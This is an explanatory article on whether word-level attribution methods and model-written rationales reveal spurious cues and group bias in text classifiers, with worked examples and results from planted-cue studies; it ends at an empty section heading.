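# Using model-generated rationales to detect spurious cues and demographic bias in text classifiers

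## Text classifiers, spurious cues, group bias and rationales

A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. It can be right most of the time and still have a poor basis for its labels. It may rely on a spurious cue, which is a word that merely happens to occur with a label in its training data, or it may show group bias by labeling the same sentence differently depending on the social group the sentence names. One way to look for these faults is to inspect a rationale, which is any account of why the classifier gave a label. Some rationales are scores that software computes from the model, and others are explanations that a language model writes. Either kind helps find faults only to the extent that it matches what determined the label.

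### Trained and prompted classifiers

The older way to build a classifier is to train it on a large number of texts that people have labelled. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its output matches those labels as closely as it can. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses the simplest version as its illustration, in which the model reduces each sentence to a count of its words. Every word in the vocabulary has a coefficient. The model adds up the coefficients of the words in the sentence, and a logistic function turns the sum into a probability. A word with a large positive coefficient pushes the sentence towards one label, and a word with a large negative coefficient pushes it towards the other. Neural networks such as BERT, a fairly small language model that researchers often adapt for classification, replace the sum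 with a far more complicated calculation that can take context into account, but they are still trained to reproduce the labels.

The newer way is to prompt a large language model: a developer supplies the text with an instruction and asks for a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts the two. A trained moderation classifier has to infer the rules from thousands of examples, because the written policy is never part of its input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the text together and returns a verdict along with its reasoning. The company uses a related internal tool in production, and in some launches safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a moderation model with a similar output: safe or unsafe, the categories of violation, and a written critique giving the grounds. Meta announced in March 2026 that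 it would use advanced AI models for moderation. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists better explanations for users among the possible benefits, and inherent bias among the risks. (The Board is the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.)

Classifiers that return only a label are still widely used. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its reasoning model, and it uses small, fast classifiers to select content for the slower reasoning model to check. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a label-only model with 395 million parameters matched much larger models that reason first, at about a hundredth of the cost. If that holds generally, accuracy is a weak argument for written reasons in moderation. The better argument is that people can learn something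 about the decision from them, but this depends on whether the reasons are true.

### Why a good test score can hide a bad cue

A spurious cue is a text feature that predicts the label in the data but is not a reason for it. Wang and Culotta give the example of "Spielberg" in film reviews. Many of Steven Spielberg's films got good reviews, so a classifier learns a positive coefficient for his name, although the name expresses no opinion. In their review data, the name of the action star Steven Seagal had a coefficient larger in magnitude than that of the word "failure".

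Developers normally test a classifier on texts held back from training, and they usually draw both sets at random from one collection. If "Spielberg" goes with praise in the training reviews, it goes with praise in the test reviews too, so relying on the name improves the classifier's test score. The cue causes errors only in less common cases, such as a negative review of a Spielberg film, and a random sample contains few of those. Removing the cue may not raise the test score at all. The fault shows up when the data change, for example because Spielberg makes a bad film, or when someone collects the less common cases and scores them separately, as Wang and Culotta did.

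A model does not necessarily use a cue that exists in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give the example of the word "never" in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but this alone does not show whether a BERT model trained on MNLI uses the word.

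### When the cue is the name of a group

The same mechanism produces demographic bias when the cue is an identity term, a word that names or signals a social group, such as "Muslim" or "gay". Suppose a toxicity classifier processes 10,000 comments with these results:

| Comments | Number | Flagged as toxic | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Harmless, containing "gay" | 200 | 80 | 80 | 40% |
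| Harmless, all others | 8,800 | 176 | 176 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,156 | 356 | 3.6% |

The classifier is 96.4% accurate, but it flags 40% of harmless comments containing the word "gay", twenty times the 2% rate for harmless comments without it. Lowering the 40% to 2% would spare 76 comments but raise accuracy only to 97.2%, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have little incentive to fix the disparity.

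The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses. The gap between groups in either rate is a measure of group bias. Here the false-positive gap is 38 percentage points. The false-negative gap depends on how the 100 misses divide between the groups. If 50 of the toxic comments contain "gay" and the classifier misses one of them, its false-negative rate is 2% for toxic comments with the word and 10.4% for those without it, a gap in the opposite direction from the false-positive gap. For more than two groups, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, average the groups' rates and add up each group's distance from that average. With two groups, this sum equals the difference between their rates.

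*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes work at Jigsaw, a Google unit, on a toxicity classifier for Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man" because of an imbalance in the 127,820 training comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly a tenth of the comments were toxic, more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic, which left the model little evidence of the word's harmless use. To balance the use of the affected terms, the team added 4,620 text samples from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, and retrained the model.

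The ordinary test scores did not reflect the fault or its partial repair. On 31,866 ordinary held-out comments, the chance that a toxic comment scored above a harmless one was 0.960 before the repair and 0.959 after it. The team had also generated 77,000 examples from template sentences, such as "I am" or "I hate all" followed by an identity term. On these examples, the sum of the differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate fell by 29% after the repair.

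Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, followed with a study of 1.8 million real comments, 450,000 of which are labeled for the identities they mention. Among comments that mentioned homosexuality, 28% were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. They also compared two versions of Perspective, a public toxicity scorer. In the first version, a harmless template sentence with the word "homosexual" scored below a toxic sentence from the rest of the set only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. In the sixth version, after a fix like the one Dixon and colleagues had proposed, this rose to 91%. On real comments, the improvement was mainly in short ones.

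Group bias persists in text classifiers despite earlier attempts to fix it. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries and found that they often rely on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and failed to flag hateful messages that used coded language.

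### Swapping the group in a single sentence

Error rates are calculated over collections of comments, but a researcher can test a classifier on a single comment by making a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of the text and keeps the rest the same. An identity swap is a counterfactual edit that replaces one group's identity term with another's. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports that a baseline toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability.

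Wang and colleagues turn the swap into a score, individual unfairness. Take the probability of the predicted label for the original text, subtract the average probability of that same label across the versions that name other groups, and ignore the sign:

individual unfairness = | p(label, original text) − average of p(label, swapped texts) |

For the pair above this is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. With three or more groups, the averaging can hide differences. Suppose a sentence about Christians has a toxicity probability of 0.6, the version about Muslims 0.9 and the version about Jews 0.3. The two swaps average 0.6, so individual unfairness is zero, although each swap changed the probability by 0.3. Garg and colleagues average the absolute differences instead and would get 0.3.

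A classifier can pass the group test and fail the swap test, or the reverse, so any claim that it is "less biased" needs to specify the measure. Garg and colleagues note that two identity terms may occur in quite different kinds of sentence, so a model can be right about every sentence in the data and wrong about the swapped ones, which the data never contained. Wang and colleagues found the opposite case when they trained BERT with added identity-swapped examples from Civil Comments, a dataset released by Borkan and colleagues. For race, average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50, but the false-positive gap rose from 0.50 to 5.88 and the false-negative gap from 10.04 to 18.45.

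### Proxies

A text can signal a demographic group without naming it. *The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that labelled a cheerful message correctly when it contained "Yes, I going to be a great guest", but labelled it negative when the wording was "Yup, I goin to be a great guest", which the paper associates with African American writers. To see how this arises, the researchers built a training set with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and equal numbers of white and Black authors, but in which four in five tweets by white authors were happy and four in five by Black authors were sad. The resulting model missed 63% of the happy tweets by Black authors and 21% of those by white authors. Differences in style were enough to produce this gap, since no tweet stated its author's race.

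Résumés contain many demographic proxies. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested language models on anonymised résumés after adding one line about membership of a college alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés for Singapore and found that the languages a candidate lists are enough to infer ethnicity.

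Proxies are harder to deal with than identity terms. A word-list search will not find them, and dialect cannot be tested by swapping a single word. A college name also indicates prestige and region as well as race, so if swapping the name changes the decision, that alone does not show which of these the model used.

### When a group word is fair evidence

Whether a cue is spurious depends on what the label means. If a classifier detects general rudeness, the word "Muslim" is a spurious cue because it is not evidence of rudeness. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) adopts the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers attacks on people because of who they are, for instance because of their religion, but not personal insults in general. A classifier that uses this definition has to identify which group a sentence is about, so "Muslim" is legitimate evidence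 about the target, though not evidence of an attack.

Even within one task, there are exceptions. "That's so gay" is arguably an insult and "That's so straight" is not, so Garg and colleagues do not require equal scores for pairs like this. They focus on harmless comments, where they expect fewer such pairs. Wang and colleagues leave out comments with slurs because a slur can be a fair reason to call a comment toxic.

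Statistics alone cannot separate spurious cues from genuine ones. Ravuru and Srivastava define a correlation as spurious when the probability of a label, given some attribute, differs from the label's overall probability. Taken literally, this definition covers "wonderful" in a film review as well as "Spielberg". Wang and Culotta rely on human judgement instead, treating a word as genuine evidence if one would expect it to help determine the label, all else being equal. Their two annotators agreed on about 96% of words, which suggests that this judgement is usually easy for single words, though it is probably harder for a college name.

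### Rationales, faithful and plausible

A word-level rationale either scores each word's contribution to the label or picks out the words or passages that mattered. In the simple model that adds up coefficients, the coefficients already serve as scores. Neural networks need a separate method, such as deleting a word and measuring how much the output changes.

A written rationale, meaning an explanation in sentences, can influence a language model's label only if the model writes it before the label. Wang and colleagues left this reasoning-first approach out of their study of word scores because the scores then pointed mainly to the model's intermediate reasoning rather than to the comment. Tan and colleagues found that prompting for explanations may amplify bias in hiring decisions.

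Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a rationale's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the label, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Consider one of the 80 harmless comments that the classifier in the table flagged, and suppose the word "gay" alone triggered the flag. A faithful word-level rationale would put nearly all the weight on "gay", which is a poor justification for the label but shows an auditor the fault. A written rationale stating that the comment demeans a minority would sound like a proper reason but hide the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

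Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations improve people's decisions does not establish faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its label. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and they propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

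The worry is greater for language models because they are good at writing fluent explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and adds that researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that hallucination researchers use "faithful" differently, to describe output that sticks to the user's input.

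Researchers can't directly observe the true reason for a classifier's decision, so they have to set up tests in which they know at least part of it. They can plant a spurious cue in the training data, such as a meaningless word that always accompanies one label, and check whether the rationale identifies it. They can also edit the input and see whether the decisions change. If changing a candidate's apparent race shifts a model's hiring decisions but its written rationales never mention race, the model has an unverbalized bias.

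## How word-level rationales are computed and how often they find a planted cue

A word-count classifier is a good test case for the methods that neural networks need, because its coefficients already serve as the correct word scores. Suppose a toxicity classifier has an intercept (its starting score) of −2.0 and coefficients of +3.0 for "gay", −0.2 for "couple" and 0 for all other words. For "The gay couple moved in", the raw score, called the logit, is −2.0 + 3.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.69 that the comment is toxic. An empty comment would have a logit of −2.0 and a probability of 0.12. The words together add 0.57 to the probability, and the increase comes from "gay".

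### Deleting a word

Occlusion removes or masks one word at a time and records how much the output changes:

occlusion score of a word = f(text) − f(text without the word)

Here f is the classifier's output for the label in question, as a probability or a logit. Removing "gay" lowers the toy classifier's logit to −2.2 and its probability to 0.10, so the word scores 0.59. Removing "couple" raises the probability to 0.73, so "couple" scores −0.04. The two scores add up to 0.55, not the 0.57 that the words contribute together, because on a logistic curve each word's effect on the probability depends on the other words. If f is the logit, occlusion recovers the coefficients exactly.

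Occlusion also works on prompted language models, where f can be the log-probability of the label that the model generates. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method does not require access to a model's gradients. An outside auditor can therefore use it on a commercial model if the company returns probabilities.

The method assumes that a word's contribution equals the drop in probability when the word is deleted. This fails when either of two words would be enough to produce the prediction. Suppose "gay" and "lesbian" both had a coefficient of 9.0 and a comment contained both, with no other word that affected the prediction. Deleting either one would leave the probability at 0.999, so each would score about 0.001, but deleting both would lower the probability to 0.12. Deletion also produces odd sentences, and the output may drop simply because the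 model never saw anything like them in training, a point Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) make about altered images in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A variant called sampling and occlusion also varies the neighbouring words, which makes the score depend less on one particular context.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output would change if the input changed very slightly. For the toy classifier, the gradient of the probability with respect to the count of "gay" is the coefficient times p × (1 − p), or 3.0 × 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.64. The gradient for "couple" is −0.04.

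In a neural network, each word enters as an embedding, a long list of numbers (768 of them in the standard BERT model). The gradient for a word is then a list of 768 slopes, which someone has to reduce to a single score. Write g₁, g₂, … for the slopes, e₁, e₂, … for the numbers in the embedding and d for the length of the list. Three common choices are:

- L2 norm = √(g₁² + g₂² + … )
- mean = (g₁ + g₂ + … ) / d
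- gradient times input = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …

The L2 norm is unsigned (never negative), so it shows how sensitive the output is to a word but not which label the word favours. On the toy classifier it would give "couple" +0.04, as if the word made the comment look more toxic. The mean and gradient-times-input scores are signed. A positive score means that the word pushes towards the label, and a negative score means that it pushes away. Unsigned scores are enough for an auditor who only wants to find suspicious words, but an auditor who wants to argue that an identity term pushes comments towards "toxic" needs signed scores or a further test.

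All gradient scores measure the slope of the output at the original text. Gradient times input treats that slope as constant while the word is removed, which is true only if the output changes linearly. Where the output curve flattens, a stronger cue can get a smaller score. For example, if "gay" had a coefficient of 9.0 in the toy classifier, the probability for "The gay couple moved in" would be 0.999. The logistic curve is almost flat there, so gradient times input on the probability would give the word a score of just 0.01, even though deleting it would cut the probability to 0.10.

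### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with this flattening. The method starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the real text, adding up the slopes on the way:

integrated gradient of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, b is the baseline and α runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (real text). In practice, software averages the slopes at a few dozen or a few hundred points along the line, then adds up the results for all the numbers in a word's embedding to get the word's score. With an empty comment as the baseline, "gay" scores 0.61 and "couple" scores −0.04 in the toy classifier. With the coefficient of 9.0, "gay" scores 0.90, compared with 0.01 under gradient times input.

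The scores always add up to f(text) − f(baseline), a property called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score, so 0.61 is a share of an actual change in the output. But every score is relative to the baseline, and text has no obvious baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros. Others use the embedding of a mask or padding token. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or a special marker that the model treats like one. The points between the baseline and the text's embeddings don't correspond to any text. For example, no word lies halfway between a mask token and "gay".

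### LIME and SHAP

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates a complicated classifier near one text with a simple one. The software makes many copies of the text, each with a random set of words removed or masked, and gets the classifier's output for every copy. It then looks for the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ closeness(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]²

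For each copy z, zᵢ is 1 if word i is still present and 0 otherwise, and copies closer to the original count for more. The weights are the word scores. LIME assumes that the classifier behaves almost linearly around the text, and it shares occlusion's problem with odd sentences. Because the copies are random, a second run can produce different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against ignoring this uncertainty.

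SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, and record how much each word changes the output when it arrives. A word's score is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula, for a text with n words:

score of word i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

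The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in the set, and v(S) is the output when only those words are present. In the toy case, "gay" raises the output by 0.61 if it is added before "couple" and by 0.59 if it is added after, so its score is the average, 0.60. SHAP also works for the comment in which "gay" and "lesbian" were each sufficient. Whichever is added first raises the output by 0.88 and the other by almost nothing, so each scores 0.44 instead of the 0.001 from occlusion. Lundberg and Lee show that only one way of assigning additive scores has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the scores add up to the output.

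Exact SHAP scores are rarely practical to compute, since even a 20-word comment has more than a million subsets of words. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the general-purpose approximation, Kernel SHAP, assumes that features are independent and the model is linear. Computing v(S) also requires deciding what it means for a word to be absent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) compare filling the gaps with reference values, regardless of the remaining words, with averaging the output over inputs that share the remaining words. The two methods agree only when features occur independently, and words in a sentence depend on each other.

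For the toy classifier, the choice of method hardly matters:

| Method (scores on the probability) | "gay" | "couple" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.64 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | −0.04 | 0.57 |
| SHAP | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.57 |
| LIME, with all word combinations equally weighted | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.57 |

The choice of attribution method can matter a great deal for more complicated functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs rise from zero to 1 and 3, integrated gradients credit the first input with the whole change, while the SHAP rule splits the credit equally. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment with six methods and four tasks in which the median rank correlation between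 two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They conclude that every method has built-in assumptions, which researchers should report with the scores. People can also deliberately change what a method highlights while hardly affecting the predictions.

### Attention weights

Language models such as BERT contain attention heads, components that copy information from some words to others. Each head calculates a weight for every word it can copy from:

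attention weight on word j = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

The vector q belongs to the position that receives the information, kⱼ belongs to word j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like a ready-made rationale, and they require no extra computation.

The trouble is that a weight measures how much a head copies from a word and leaves out what it copies. A head can put a high weight on a word whose vector has no bearing on the label. Weights are also unsigned, and a model has many heads in several layers. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, therefore multiply each weight by the effect of the copied information:

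score of word i = Σ (attention weight on i) × (push towards one label from what the head copies from i)

The sum covers only heads with a large effect on the label. In tests on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, this method and LIME separated planted actor names from neutral names better than integrated gradients did. This method needs one run of the model, while the version of LIME tested needs 3,000. But a head may also copy from a full stop where the model has gathered the meaning of the whole sentence, which would give the full stop a misleadingly high score.

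### Classifiers that see only a selected passage

All the methods so far explain a classifier after the fact. An alternative is to build one that bases its label on a small part of the text. One network, the selector, marks each word with 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and a second network, the predictor, receives only the words marked 1. Developers train the two together to make this total as small as possible:

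prediction error on the kept words + λ₁ × |share of words kept − target share| + λ₂ × (number of switches between kept and dropped)

The last two terms keep the selection short and in one piece, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. Of the methods covered here, only this one guarantees that the dropped words play no part in the predictor's decision. If the selector passed on only the word "gay" and the predictor labeled the comment toxic, that word alone would have been enough to produce the label.

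The guarantee does not extend to the selector, which reads the entire text. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that the selector and predictor can together create a spurious cue that the data did not contain. Their example is a beer review in which the selected rationale is a single full stop. If the selector happens to pick full stops from positive reviews and other text from negative ones, the predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", and further training reinforces the pattern.

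To demonstrate the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick 10% of each text without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same snippets, so they contained little real evidence of sentiment. The first predictor did not generalise well to new texts, which suggests that it had partly memorised its training snippets. Still, a developer who saw high training accuracy and a neat rationale might not notice the problem. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose adding a third network that looks for such meaningless patterns, which the predictor then learns to treat as uninformative.

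### Testing the methods with planted cues

It is not possible to tell from the formulas which method would find a spurious cue in a real neural network. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a film review classified by a BERT sentiment model. The L2 norm of the gradient gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the text, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

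Their solution was to plant cues, so that they knew the correct answer. They used short film reviews of about 20 tokens, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. To each dataset they added copies of existing texts, enlarging it by 20%. They inserted invented tokens at random positions in these copies and set the labels to match. There were three kinds of cue:

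- **Single token:** one invented token always means label 0 and another always means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present and the label depends on which comes first.

For the two-token cues, one of the tokens was also inserted alone into some of the original texts, with their labels unchanged, so that the model had to learn the combination.

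They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, and checked that the models used the cues. On test texts whose labels depended only on the cue, every model trained with planted cues scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a standard test would have missed the models' reliance on the cues.

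The main measure was precision: of the highest-scoring tokens (one for a single-token cue, two for the others), what share had the researchers planted? A method that always found one token of a pair and always missed the other would score 0.50. The ranges below cover the three datasets:

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, single token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
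| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

BERT's mean-gradient figures and the integrated-gradients figures use logits. Integrated gradients start from a mask token for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM, and LIME uses the unknown-word token for both models.

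On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient ranked the single planted token, which alone determined the label, first in 99% of texts. Gradient times input missed it in 41% to 71% of texts. On the LSTM, however, gradient times input found all the single-token cues, while the L2 norm missed most of them in the toxicity data. Bastings and colleagues suspect that shortcut connections between BERT's layers make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

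They also measured rank, which is how far down the list of scores one has to go to find all the planted tokens. The L2 norm on BERT achieved the best possible rank, one or two, in all nine tests. LIME did much worse on rank than its precision suggests. For the token-in-context cue in long reviews, its precision was 0.77, but its average rank was 97. When LIME missed one of the two tokens, that token tended to be far down the list, so a developer who read only the top ten words would have seen half of the rule.

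Settings that users might overlook had large effects on precision. For the single-token cue in short reviews, integrated gradients on BERT had a precision of 0.29 with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with a mask token and 0.79 with a padding token. In long reviews, precision fell to 0.28 with the padding token and rose to 0.99 with the mask token. On toxicity, using probabilities instead of logits reduced precision with the mask token from 0.69 to 0.27. Increasing the number of LIME copies from 100 to 1,000 raised LIME's precision on the same task from 0.67 to 0.98, and using 3,000 added little.

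These figures are dated, and they come from one training run per model. The planted tokens were also easier to find than most real cues because they always determined the label. Still, for any model, a rationale that fails to highlight a cue is weak evidence that the classifier ignores it, unless someone has shown that the same method, with the same settings, finds a similar cue in a similar model. Which method to use is just as unsettled for hate speech, on which Wang and colleagues compared 16 explanation variants.

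More recently, *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) introduced new gradient-based scores and tested them on six large language models and two datasets. The new scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers removed highly scored tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. This tests whether the scores identify influential words, but no cue was planted, so the results don't show how often the scores would find one.

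*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) comes closer to a test with a known answer. It uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by a single known edit, and applies SHAP to a language model's internal features instead of the words in the text. SHAP ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79% of the time when the edit inserted something, but only 52% of the time, barely above chance, when the edit removed something. Removal may be harder to detect because the evidence is no longer in the text, though the experiment does not establish the reason.

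### Cues that nobody is looking for

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, who planted the tokens themselves, an auditor usually does not know which tokens are spurious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with image classifiers in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes switched its prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as clean if this happened less than 10% of the time.

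The researchers produced heat maps, the image equivalent of word scores, with four methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which uses a modified gradient). They compared maps on a similarity scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. For the tag in hand X-rays, maps from the faulty model scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marks only the tag. The methods therefore worked reasonably well for a visible cue in images that contained it, but all four did poorly when the cue was blur.

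The false alarms are more troubling. The researchers also gave tagged images to the clean model, which ignored the tag, and compared its maps with the same ideal map. In the dog photographs, the similarity was 0.73 to 0.81 for the clean model and 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty one. With the plain gradient, the clean model's map was closer to the ideal than the faulty model's, at 0.76 against 0.71. Someone looking at a highlighted tag could hardly have told which of the two models depended on it.

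For unknown cues, the researchers compared the two models' maps on images without the cue. If the maps look alike, the user has no sign of the fault. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. That is weak on the paper's scale, so those maps did differ. But the difference is of little use to someone who has no clean model for comparison and doesn't know what to look for.

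A study of 200 people supports the same conclusion. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those not warned about possible cues, the faulty model's median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, which is more cautious but not a rejection. The SmoothGrad median was also 3 among people who were warned. The median fell to 2 only among warned people who saw results from TCAV, a method that measures a model's reliance on a concept the user names in advance.

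Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, so their percentages don't carry over to text. Absent cues are still a problem, because a word-level rationale can highlight only words that are in the text. In the Wikipedia data that Dixon and colleagues described, 0.5% of comments contained "gay", so a random sample of 100 comments would have only a 39% chance of including one of them. An identity term resembles the hospital tag because it sits in one place and a reader can recognise it. Dialect is probably more like the blur, since it is spread over many words. False alarms are also possible in text, but Bastings and colleagues did not measure them, because they scored planted tokens only in models that used those tokens. A test for false alarms would be easy to add by inserting the same tokens into texts given to a model that never learned the rule.

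Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations of this kind do contain evidence of unknown cues, even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it is faulty. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models on images of simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

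Accuracy with heat maps from integrated gradients was 72% to 83% on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, it was still at least 98% for images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these maps that a person could have used.

This answers the claim that the information is missing, but it does not give an auditor a working tool. The second classifier learned from 140 models, all with the same cue, whose faults the researchers knew. The cue was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it to the classifier. An auditor with one toxicity classifier and no list of suspected cues has no such training set, and anyone able to build one would already know the cue well enough to test for it directly.

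### Unequal quality for men and women

A rationale method could also work better for texts about one group than about another. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six methods (gradients, integrated gradients, a version of each multiplied by the input, LIME and SHAP) on five language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Some of the data consisted of sentence pairs such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital", for which the models had to identify the gender. The researchers also used a set of gender stereotypes and short text versions of criminal records, from which the models predicted reoffending.

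The researchers measured the quality of the explanations in seven ways. One measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the words that the explanation ranks highest. A larger drop suggests a more faithful explanation. Other measures covered how concentrated the scores were and how much they changed after a slight change to the input. Quality differed significantly between male and female texts in 72.4% of the 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and training run. In 54.8% of the combinations, the difference also exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers' threshold for a considerable effect. By method, this second share ranged from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for integrated gradients multiplied by the input, with SHAP at 59% and LIME at 57%.

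The models' accuracy on the sentence pairs did not differ significantly by gender, so unequal accuracy does not explain the result. Biased training data does not fully explain it either. When the researchers trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on only the balanced sentence pairs, more than 80% of the runs still showed a significant difference.

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the disparity, but the models may contribute more than this suggests. A classifier choosing between two genders could learn to detect female words and treat everything else as male. Removing "he" would then change little, so even a perfectly faithful rationale would get a low comprehensiveness score for male sentences. This explanation fits the findings that the faithfulness gap often had the same direction for all methods applied to a given model, and that differences were less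 frequent in the reoffending data, where gender matters less to the label. A method's average score can hide a weakness on one group's texts, so developers who use rationales to look for bias should run the planted-cue test separately for each group.

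## Cases where word-level rationales exposed a spurious cue

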